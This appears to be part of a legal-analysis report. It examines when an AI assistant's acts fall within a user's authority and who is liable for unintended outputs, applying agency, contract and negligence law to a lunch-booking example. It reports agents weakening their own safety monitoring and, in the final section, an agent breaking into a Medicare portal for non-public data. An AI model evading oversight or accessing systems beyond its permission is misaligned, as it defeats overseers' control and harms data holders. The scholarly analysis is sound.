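A better test would have users write down what they want, and what they would refuse, before they see any output. Researchers could also assign the wishes at random, for example by telling half the users that the team is free next Friday and the other half next Monday. This would let them vary the wish and the wording separately.

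| What changes | What stays the same | What a good assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| The wish, with users choosing their own words | The calendar and other records | Changes the day to fit the wish |
| The wording | The wish | Keeps the same day |
| The wish | The wording | Changes the day if the records reveal the wish, and otherwise asks |

Ordinary benchmarks mostly miss what the last row tests. Suppose every user types "next week" and the records don't show which day they mean. If an assistant that never asks has a high success rate, that may show only that most users wanted the day it usually picks.

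The number of runs needed depends on how closely the assistant's output follows what the user wants. If five users who want Friday all get Friday and five who want Monday all get Monday, the evidence is already strong, because chance alone would produce so clean a split at most once in 252 tests. Far more runs are needed when the output follows the user's wish only weakly. If the assistant books Friday for 65 percent of users who want Friday and 55 percent of users who want Monday, a test needs about 370 runs from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

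Researchers have run parts of this test. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning and compared success rates. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) changed one detail of a request, such as a number, and had the simulated user correct it later. A checker rejected any edit that altered more than that detail. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) held 48 conversations fixed and gave each six different intentions, but it tested simulated users, not assistants. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes generating scenarios close to the original until there is enough evidence to say whether an agent acted intentionally.

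No published study appears to have combined these steps with real users whose wishes were recorded beforehand. The comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people comes closest, because the people were given tasks with goals fixed in advance. Researchers could extend it into the full test by adding a second version of each task with one detail of the goal changed, and checking whether the agent's result changes to match.

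## When does an assistant's act fall within the authority the user gave?

A user can authorise something they never thought about. For example, someone who asks an assistant to move a lunch has also permitted it to send updated invitations. The law of agency, which developed around people who send others to do business for them, has rules about what such permission covers.

Agency involves a principal, an agent who acts for them, and a *third party* the agent deals with, such as a caterer. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal must show that they want the agent to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent must agree. The agent can then make contracts that bind the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) points out that third parties could never rely on agents if principals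 could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest.

An agent's power to bind the principal can come from three places:

| Kind of authority | Where it comes from | Lunch example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | What the principal told the agent to do | Moving the lunch into next week |
| Implied | What the task requires or normally involves | Sending the team new invitations |
| Apparent | What the principal led the third party to believe | Changing an order through an account the office opened for the assistant |

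Express and implied authority together make up *actual authority*. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives an example of implied authority in which an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy fuel at the principal's expense. A federal court in Texas held in 1999 that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. But a court held in 2018 that a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form.

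Apparent authority protects third parties, who usually don't know what the principal told the agent. Suppose the office has paid every bill on the assistant's catering account for a year, and then tells the assistant not to change menus. If the assistant changes one anyway, it lacks actual authority, but the caterer never heard about the instruction and may reasonably assume that the order is authorized. The caterer's belief has to come from something the office said or did, because an agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it.

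### What the agent could reasonably believe

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. The scope of that authority depends on how "the agent reasonably understands" those words and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the phrase is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it in context.

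Under this test, the principal's private intention matters only if the agent knows of it. Suppose the team has eaten together every Friday for a year, and the user wants Monday this time but types only "next week". An assistant that books next Friday has acted within its authority. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) held that when an agent adopts a reasonable reading that the principal did not intend, the principal bears the loss. The user's wish for Monday would count if the assistant knew of it, for instance from earlier in the conversation. A message about Monday that arrived an hour after the booking would not change whether the booking was authorised.

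Desai and Riedl illustrate the test with a human office assistant. At 3 p.m., the boss hands the assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant could send it by the US Postal Service for $75, UPS for $100 or FedEx for $150, and chooses FedEx. The boss might have preferred to save $75, but gave no instructions about cost. Because of this, and because the document was urgent and FedEx is an ordinary way to send one, Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority to spend the $150.

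A spending limit affects whether an act falls within the agent's authority. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a principal who allows up to $100 for overnight delivery. An agent who picks UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75 is probably acting reasonably if the mail has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the limit and may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

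### Monday, the menu and the fee

Whether the assistant had authority to book next Monday, outcome B, depends mainly on what it could see. If the calendar shows a year of Friday lunches, a reasonable person would take "next week" to mean the usual day, and the assistant had no authority to book Monday. If past lunches fell on various days and the user has never seemed to mind, the user has probably left the choice of day to the assistant, much as the boss left the choice of courier. In that case Monday is authorised, even if the user privately hoped for Friday.

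Outcome C, the more expensive menu, is easier to judge. Moving a lunch neither requires nor normally involves changing the food, so the assistant lacked actual authority, although the user could ratify the change later. The assistant might have had authority if the caterer had stopped offering the old menu and the new one cost a few cents more. If the new menu cost much more, the assistant should have asked.

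Whether the assistant had authority for outcome D, cancelling and rebooking, depends on the caterer's system. If the booking can't be moved any other way, cancelling is a necessary step, and a small fee is like the fuel for the drive. If the system offers a free change of date, the fee was unnecessary and the assistant had no authority to incur it. Between these cases, the size of the fee and the urgency of the task both matter. The boss's document had to arrive by morning, but nothing suggests that the team lunch is worth a $200 fee.

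"Necessary or incidental" is therefore narrower than "useful for finishing the job". An act also doesn't fall within an agent's authority just because it happens during an authorised task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring systems while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

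### When the agent should see two readings

Suppose the assistant has no record of earlier lunches. An instruction to arrange lunch "next week" could then mean any day, or the usual day, which the user expects the assistant to know. Under section 44 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, the 1958 predecessor of the current Restatement, an agent who has no way of noticing that an instruction is ambiguous may act on a reasonable reading. But an agent who should realise that the instruction has conflicting readings ordinarily has no authority to pick one and must ask the principal.

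In the Supreme Court of Missouri case *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978), a brokerage bore a loss of about $5,000 because its broker had acted on an ambiguous instruction without checking what the client meant. In July 1972, David Leahy told the broker to buy 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum, in which trading was suspended. Leahy said he wanted the broker to buy after trading resumed. The broker remembered an instruction to buy when the market opened, and placed the order during the suspension. The order committed Leahy to a pooled price of $18.25, and by the time he heard about it the shares were selling for $16. He refused to pay, and the brokerage later sold the shares at $13.25 and sued him for the loss. The court held that the broker should have seen that the instruction could be read in two ways.

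In *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1970), a divorced father had sold land and told the company handling the payments to send his share of each $200 monthly instalment to his former wife for child support. The buyers paid off the balance early, and the company sent her $9,749.31 at once. A year later, he learned that the children were in foster care. The instructions didn't clearly cover a lump sum, and the court held that the company had a duty to ask him before paying it.

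In both cases thousands of dollars were at stake and the agent could have settled the matter with a phone call. The rule applies "ordinarily", which leaves room for exceptions when less is at stake, such as a calendar entry that the user can undo with one message. The assistant can also look for an act that fits both readings. Suppose the calendar shows that the user usually picks Fridays. Monday would suit the user only if they don't mind which day it is, but next Friday would also suit them if they want the usual day, so the assistant can book Friday without asking.

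The older rule resembles the Look-or-Ask standard for AI agents, but it concerns what the principal's words mean, while Look-or-Ask mostly concerns facts the agent can check in a record. The broker in *Rowland*, for example, could not have learned what Leahy wanted by studying the market.

### Carrying the rules over to AI

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents need rules of this kind because their instructions will always be incomplete. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform the agent may use, what it may sell, and how it may find customers. In Kolt's view, a principal and agent work out the agent's authority through repeated interpretation and interaction, and he expects AI agents to need a similar process.

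He suggests two ways to limit AI agents' discretion. Developers could train agents to be uncertain about what their users want, which should make them more likely to ask. The law could also impose a duty of loyalty, requiring agents to act only for the principal's benefit. Under the Restatement, a reasonable agent interprets its instructions in light of this duty, so it can't exploit a gap in them for its own profit. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. Outcome C would look much worse if the assistant's developer earned a commission on expensive menus.

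Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and lawsuits, will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions too fast for people to follow. Desai and Riedl agree that penalties won't work on a program, but they are more optimistic about technical controls. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them. Their main example is the *API*, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. An AI agent can't buy anything from a shop unless the shop's software accepts the order. An office could give its assistant a catering account that allows it to change dates but not to change menus or approve charges, and the caterer would know the exact limits of the assistant's authority.

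Such an account would prevent outcome C and the fee in outcome D, but not outcome B, because the interface would accept a request to move the lunch to Monday as well as a request for Friday. Limits on an account can stop acts that the user didn't authorise, but an act isn't authorised just because the account allows it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes technical permission from legal authority. According to the paper, current protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to use a system, but not what legal authority it acted under. The paper proposes registering AI agents to identifiable people or companies and checking each act against machine-readable legal terms. Somebody would still have to write a term that covered the choice of day for the lunch.

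### Can software have reasonable beliefs?

The Restatement doesn't count software as an agent, because an agent has to consent, which a program can't do, and has to be a person, which can mean a company but not a program. Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, therefore uses the doctrine only by analogy. Desai and Riedl also warn against stretching the analogy, because treating software as a legal person could let the people behind it avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried something like this when it suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

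A harder problem is that the test depends on belief. A human agent must reasonably believe that the principal wants the act. A secretary who is sure that the user would refuse the rebooking fee has no authority to pay it, even if a stranger reading the same message would think it acceptable. Whether an AI model believes anything is disputed, and Kolt adds that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know".

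Even if an assistant has no beliefs, we can ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information it had. That information is often easier to establish for software than for people. Logs can show which message, calendar entries and search results reached the model, but there is no such record of what the secretary had in mind. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for ascribing intentions to AI programs and judging the programs by objective standards of this kind. Desai and Riedl think such language makes programs sound too human, but they note that Ayres and Balkin also end up asking which person should be responsible.

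It is less clear what the assistant should have looked up. A secretary might be excused for not checking a year of old lunches, but an AI assistant can search the whole calendar in seconds. Agency law expects agents with special skills to use them, so by analogy the assistant should probably count as having notice of the Friday habit.

If the assistant writes in its reasoning that the user would object to a fee and then pays it, a purely objective test, which leaves out the assistant's beliefs, would exclude the most incriminating evidence. It would be sensible to count such a statement against authority, but not to treat its absence as proof that the assistant "believed" it had permission.

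### The run or the choice to deploy?

The lunch assistant can interpret the same request as Friday in one run and Monday in the next, even with identical information. The analogy to a secretary still holds, because two competent secretaries might also choose different days. Both choices are authorised if the user left the day open, but if only Friday was reasonable, a run that chooses Monday exceeds the assistant's authority.

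The random draw matters when the assistant doesn't know whether the user cares about the day. Suppose a secretary sees that "next week" might mean Friday or Monday, and tosses a coin. If she reasonably thinks the user is indifferent, the coin is a good way to choose. If she thinks the user has a particular day in mind but can't tell which, she has noticed conflicting readings and ordinarily has to ask rather than rely on the coin. A developer who runs the request many times and sees the assistant split between the two days also has evidence that the request has conflicting readings.

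Judging the user's decision to use the assistant might seem fairer than judging any single run, because the user can't control which output is sampled but can decide whether to rely on the assistant. On this view, someone who knowingly uses an assistant that pays a needless fee in 5 percent of runs has accepted those fees.

Expecting an assistant to make some errors doesn't seem to give it actual authority to make them. Section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency concerns the agent's understanding when it decides how to act, so each act needs its own justification. An employer who hires a clerk knowing that he makes a mistake in one letter out of 20 hasn't authorised the mistakes. If an assistant incurs a needless fee on one lunch request in 20, an office that sends 1,000 requests a month can expect about 50 such fees, but it hasn't permitted them, and the 950 runs without a fee don't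 make the other 50 reasonable.

Past use can still affect authority, because a user can give permission through conduct as well as words. If the assistant has reported ten such fees, and the user has read the reports and paid every time without comment, a reasonable agent might conclude that fees are acceptable. The eleventh fee could then be within the assistant's authority, because the assistant has new evidence available in that run. A user who never saw the reports would have given no such signal.

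The decision to deploy the assistant matters more to the caterer, who cannot know what the user meant or how the output was sampled. It also affects who should be held responsible for any harm.

### Contracts that nobody decided to make

A vending machine can sell a drink while its owner is asleep. The owner never decided to sell that can to that customer, but it is still a sale. Contract law generally goes by what a person's conduct would convey to a reasonable observer, and setting up the machine conveys an offer to anyone with the right coins.

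American legislators applied this idea to software in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of starting or responding to transactions without a person's review. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of their actions or the terms. Under the drafters' commentary, an electronic agent is a tool rather than an agent in the Restatement's sense, and whoever uses it is responsible for its results. The drafters also foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. A federal statute of 2000 similarly protects contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

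Under the 1999 Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system can sometimes undo the transaction, if the system offered no chance to correct the error and the individual reports it promptly. That would help a user who typed 120 meals into the caterer's website instead of 12. The Act's wording doesn't cover an error by the user's own assistant.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a dispute over trades between two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using its own software. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, and it sold ether to other customers' accounts at around that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. No person on either side chose to make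 the trades. Quoine reversed them the next day, B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake.

A party can escape a contract because of its own mistake if the other side knew about the mistake, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted when programs traded for both sides. The majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software knew or believed from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had included the fallback price without expecting it to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

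The majority's approach relied on the programs being deterministic, so that they did only what their programmers had told them to do. The majority could therefore use the programmer's state of mind when he chose the price of 10 bitcoin as a substitute for an intention about each trade. This is hard to apply to a sampled assistant, because nobody at the company that developed the model knew about the lunch or programmed the model to choose Monday or the expensive menu. A court could instead look at what the user knew when sending the request, or adopt Mance's approach and ask what a reasonable person would have thought of the result. Mance's approach would be easier to apply, because it doesn't require finding a human decision behind the particular output.

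In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as it stands or adapt. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

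Under rules like these, the office would probably have to pay for the more expensive menu in outcome C. Customers often upgrade their menus, so the caterer would have no reason to suspect a mistake. An order for 1,200 meals from a team of 12 would be different, because any caterer who knew the team would call to check. What the user knew about the assistant could also matter for the fee in outcome D. A user who had seen test results showing such fees in one run out of 20 would find it hard to argue that the next one was unexpected, even though they had never authorised it.

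## Who answers for an output that nobody intended but someone could foresee?

Outcome D leaves the office with a fee that nobody wanted. The caterer can probably collect it under the rules on automated contracts. The office's chances of then recovering the money depend largely on what other people foresaw or should have foreseen.

Suppose a software company runs the assistant for many offices, using a model that another company developed. The caterer would have changed the date for free, so the fee is unnecessary.

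### Foreseeing a result and intending it

Murder and many other crimes require intent, so criminal courts have had to decide when foresight is enough to find it. In the English case *R v Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died. The prosecution did not argue that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this was not enough and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. Where death or serious injury was not the defendant's aim, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain to result from his actions and he knew that.

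The Court of Appeal explained in 2003 that this kind of foresight is evidence from which a jury can find intention, but is not itself intention. American tort law goes further. Under a rule that Ayres and Balkin (2024) quote in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain is treated as having desired it.

Philosophers disagree along similar lines. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick counted a consequence as intended if the person foresaw it as certain or probable, because people shouldn't escape responsibility for a consequence by saying they didn't want it. Anscombe attacked this view in 1958 for erasing the difference between what a person aims at and what they merely expect. The usual example compares two wartime pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other bombs a factory, knowing just as many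 civilians nearby will die. Bratman argued that their plans differ, because if the civilians left town, the first pilot would have to look for another way to kill them, while the second would still bomb the factory.

By that test the assistant doesn't intend the fee, because it wouldn't look for another charge if the caterer waived this one. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result. But people don't always judge side effects this way. In a 2003 experiment by Knobe, people read about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally. So a company that knew about the fees and didn't care might get little sympathy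 for saying it never intended them.

But we can address Sidgwick's worry without adopting his definition. The law can hold people responsible for harm because they foresaw it, or should have, without treating it as intended.

### One request and a hundred

If requests are independent, the chance of at least one needless fee in n requests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Requests | Chance of at least one fee | Average number of fees |
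|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

The fee is far from virtually certain for a user who sends one request. If the software company handles 1,000 such requests a month, it can be sure that some offices will pay, though not which ones. If the developer's tests show that the model sometimes pays for things it could get free, the developer can foresee similar charges wherever companies use the model, even if it has never heard of this caterer.

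Over time, a single user can end up in much the same position as the company. Someone who moves one lunch a week will send 100 requests in about two years and will almost certainly pay at least one fee. The user may not know this, but the company can count the fees in its records.

If near-certainty amounted to intention, the software company would intend the fees, and a car maker would intend road deaths, since anyone who sells a million cars knows that some will kill people. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes this *statistical knowledge* from knowledge that a particular act will harm a particular person. Similarly, the commentary to the American Law Institute's current Restatement of tort law limits the substantial-certainty rule to cases where the defendant knows that the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small group in one place.

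Without a limit like this, intention would depend on how requests happened to be grouped. If a hundred companies each handled one request, none of them would intend a fee, but a single company that handled all hundred would, even though the offices would pay the same amount on average.

The limit doesn't settle every case. If one office sends all hundred requests, the company can be nearly certain that this office will pay. Inferring that the company wants the fees would still be a mistake, since it would be just as content if they stopped. But if the caterer paid the company a share of each fee, and the company left the fault unfixed for that reason, the fees would be part of its plan.

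### How much foresight does carelessness require?

Liability for negligence depends on whether a person took reasonable care, and it doesn't require anyone to have predicted exactly what happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, and the explosion badly burned one of them. Although the explosion was hard to foresee, the House of Lords held that it was enough that a child could foreseeably have burned himself on a lamp. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), by contrast, a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. Those responsible for the ship could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but they were not liable for the fire because the trial judge had found that they couldn't reasonably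 have known the oil would burn on water.

The software company therefore only has to foresee that an assistant with access to booking systems might incur needless charges. It doesn't need to know the caterer's price list. Whether a loss counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm, because a description like "the assistant might do something costly" would cover nearly any loss.

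A foreseeable risk can also be too small to require precautions. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a club's ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords found the club not negligent, even though a ball was bound to hit somebody over enough seasons.

The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a person is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

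B < P × L

Suppose the fee is $15, and checking the assistant's plan takes $1 worth of the user's time. The average loss per request is 5 percent of $15, or 75 cents, which is less than the $1 check, so a user who doesn't check isn't careless. At 1,000 requests a month, the offices lose $750. For $500, the company can add a rule that stops the assistant from accepting any charge without approval. Users would then face about 50 extra questions a month, which would take $50 worth of their time. The rule would pay for itself in the first month, so a company that knows the figures and does nothing looks careless.

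In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) expects developers to argue that AI's benefits outweigh even serious risks. That argument misapplies the formula, which weighs the burden of a particular precaution. Blocking unapproved charges would preserve nearly all of AI's benefits.

Courts are often reluctant to award compensation for negligence when the loss is purely financial, so the office would probably rely on its contract with the software company. The reasoning about foresight would matter more if the assistant had ordered food that made someone ill.

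### Risks that belong to an enterprise

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer was careful. The employee must usually have acted within the scope of the job, and courts have had to decide when strange behaviour falls within that scope.

In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. A sailor came back drunk from a night ashore and, for no apparent reason, turned some wheels on the drydock wall. The wheels controlled valves that let in water, so the ship slid off its supports and part of the drydock sank. A federal appeals court held the government liable, even though nobody could have predicted that this sailor would turn those wheels that night. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that the risk was characteristic of the enterprise, because sailors have to cross the drydock to reach their ship and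 some of them, coming back drunk, will cause damage.

Friendly also distinguished foreseeing risks that a prudent person would take precautions against from foreseeing "the harm likely to flow from his long-run activity" despite all reasonable precautions. The second kind of foresight fits outcome D well. Even a software company that had done everything reasonable to prevent needless fees would know that some would remain, and it could include them in its prices. The individual user has no similar way to spread the cost.

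This liability has limits. Friendly wrote that the government would not have had to pay if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because that risk had nothing to do with keeping a ship in a drydock. Unwanted charges are a characteristic risk of software that makes bookings. It is harder to say whether breaking into the caterer's computers would be one too, and the answer may change as people learn more about what AI agents do.

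An assistant isn't an employee, so *Bushey* applies only by analogy. Another difference is that the drydock's owner could have sued the sailor, but no one can sue the assistant.

### Whose foresight counts?

Ayres and Balkin think a company shouldn't owe less care because it has replaced a person with a program. They treat AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions, and propose that the law presume such a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a legal rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program behaved reasonably. Any liability would fall on those people and their companies.

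One argument is that the law considers people's mental states largely to protect human liberty. People might stay silent if they could go to prison for an innocent remark, but a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

The people behind the program have liberty to protect, which is a serious objection to presuming intent where the penalty is criminal. The House of Lords decided in 1960 that juries could presume that a defendant intended the natural and probable consequences of his acts, and Parliament abolished that presumption for criminal trials in 1967. Ayres and Balkin can reply that they apply the presumption only to programs and judge people by their own care. That reply works well for compensation but less well for a crime that requires purpose, because an engineer who was only careless could be convicted of it.

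Their presumption also leaves open what counts as foreseeable, and to whom. When the user sends the lunch request, there is a 5 percent chance of a fee. Once the assistant has decided to cancel and opened a booking page that lists the charge, the fee is practically certain if it continues. At that point the software has the information to predict the fee, but no person is watching.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would count that information against the people responsible for the system. The paper proposes using a system's features as evidence of human fault. Its goals would be evidence of what its makers intended, its predictions evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards evidence of how much care they took. If an assistant's log contains a warning about the fee, the developer could not call the fee unforeseeable, just as a drug company can't call a side effect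 unforeseeable if its own trials predicted it. The paper also cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. The court held the owners liable even though having radios was not yet standard practice. A developer whose system has produced a warning is arguably in a worse position than the tug owners, who never received one.

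The proposal is most convincing for specific warnings like these. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat developers as knowing about risks described in the training data, though they leave the details to the courts. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every kind of harm, so almost any harm could count as foreseeable. Relying on logs could also reward developers who keep fewer of them. Mukherjee and Chang cite an existing rule that partly addresses these problems by treating sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

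A sampling probability also differs from a prediction. The 5 percent is how often the assistant will choose to cancel and rebook, and the model may have represented nothing about a fee when that output was sampled.

### Can everyone escape?

Krook examines crimes that AI agents commit by hiring people to do parts of them. In his first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee the scheme, and the people the agent hired may not have known what they were part of. The agent can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person.

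Across five scenarios with four parties each, Krook finds that a party is clearly liable in one case and not liable in nine, while in the other ten liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected. These figures overstate the gap in liability, because the AI agent itself accounts for five of the nine, and one party's innocence doesn't matter much if another party is guilty. The first scenario is more troubling because everyone might escape liability.

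Negligence doesn't fully close that gap, because users often can't foresee what an agent will do. Krook thinks they can foresee the ordinary steps of a task, such as opening an email program to send an email, and that they will have to foresee more as AI agents' faults become common knowledge. He also suggests that a user who gave an agent a criminal task could be liable for a further crime they foresaw as possible. The 1985 case he cites is no longer good law on this point, because the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing a partner's further crime is only evidence of intending to help with it.

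Krook's main remedy is *strict liability*, which makes someone liable without proof of intent or carelessness. He would impose it on users for commonly known risks, and on developers for risks to society as a whole. One model is Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. Krook thinks this is hard to apply to users, who may not know that an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only rarely and at random. A developer that has run the agent millions of times is much more likely to know.

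*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of defendant, the "A-corp", which is a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and every valid act would carry a digital certificate linking it to the company. If the lunch assistant belonged to an A-corp, the office could claim the fee from the company's funds and find out who owned the company. Arbel and colleagues argue that suing people won't be enough, because capable AI systems will pursue their own goals without telling anyone. A system that needs money and computing power to reach its goals would have a reason to avoid having to pay damages.

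The incentive works only if the systems in charge respond to it. A $15 judgment can't change an output that has already been sampled, but the A-corp's AI managers might add a rule against unapproved charges. An A-corp with little money might also be unable to pay damages. Mukherjee and Chang review similar warnings that an AI "person" could shield its makers from liability. Arbel and colleagues reply that the human owners could still be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

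Shruti Rajagopalan makes a historical objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise think that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or institutions without making the system a person. Attributing the lunch assistant's conduct this way seems simpler. The office already has a software company to sue, and adding an AI-run company would help only if the human companies were hard to find or control.

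### Courts and statutes

The best-known early ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline didn't give the discount after travel, according to another page on the same website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. It had no evidence of how the chatbot worked, and it did not find that anyone at the airline had foreseen that answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

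Later cases have been less uniform. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced a claim of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The court also rejected the argument that releasing a system that makes false statements is negligent in itself, since that would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been. The same month, as Mukherjee and Chang report, a federal court in Florida let a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, treating the chatbot's design as separate from its words. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned two-thirds of the blame for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and one-third to Tesla.

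Under a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. The software company in the lunch example could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the fee, but not that the assistant made its own decision.

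The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it in national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers injury to people, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used only for work, so it would not compensate an office that lost $15 to a caterer.

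### The Medicare portal

Outcome D is trivial, but something similar happened at a government agency in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

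OpenAI developed the model, ran the agent and set the task. Nobody tricked the agent into bypassing its safeguards, so there was no outside user to share the blame, and no gap between user and developer like the one Krook describes.

Under Australian law, showing that the break-in was foreseeable is not enough to show that OpenAI intended it. The offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires an intention to cause the access and knowledge that it is unauthorised. Under the country's Criminal Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The programmer Mortoray (2026) argues in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* that there is criminal intent because such hacks follow foreseeably from deliberate design choices. But lawyers quoted by Tucker (2026) in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny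 questions of legal accountability* expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden.

Prosecutors may also be able to rely on OpenAI's corporate culture. The Criminal Code lets them prove a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, or failed to require compliance with the law. Krook points to a related idea in Australian law, *systems intentionality*, under which a company's state of mind is inferred from its policies and practices. Running agents without the usual safeguards might show that OpenAI tolerated a risk, but prosecutors would need more evidence to show that it tolerated hacking.

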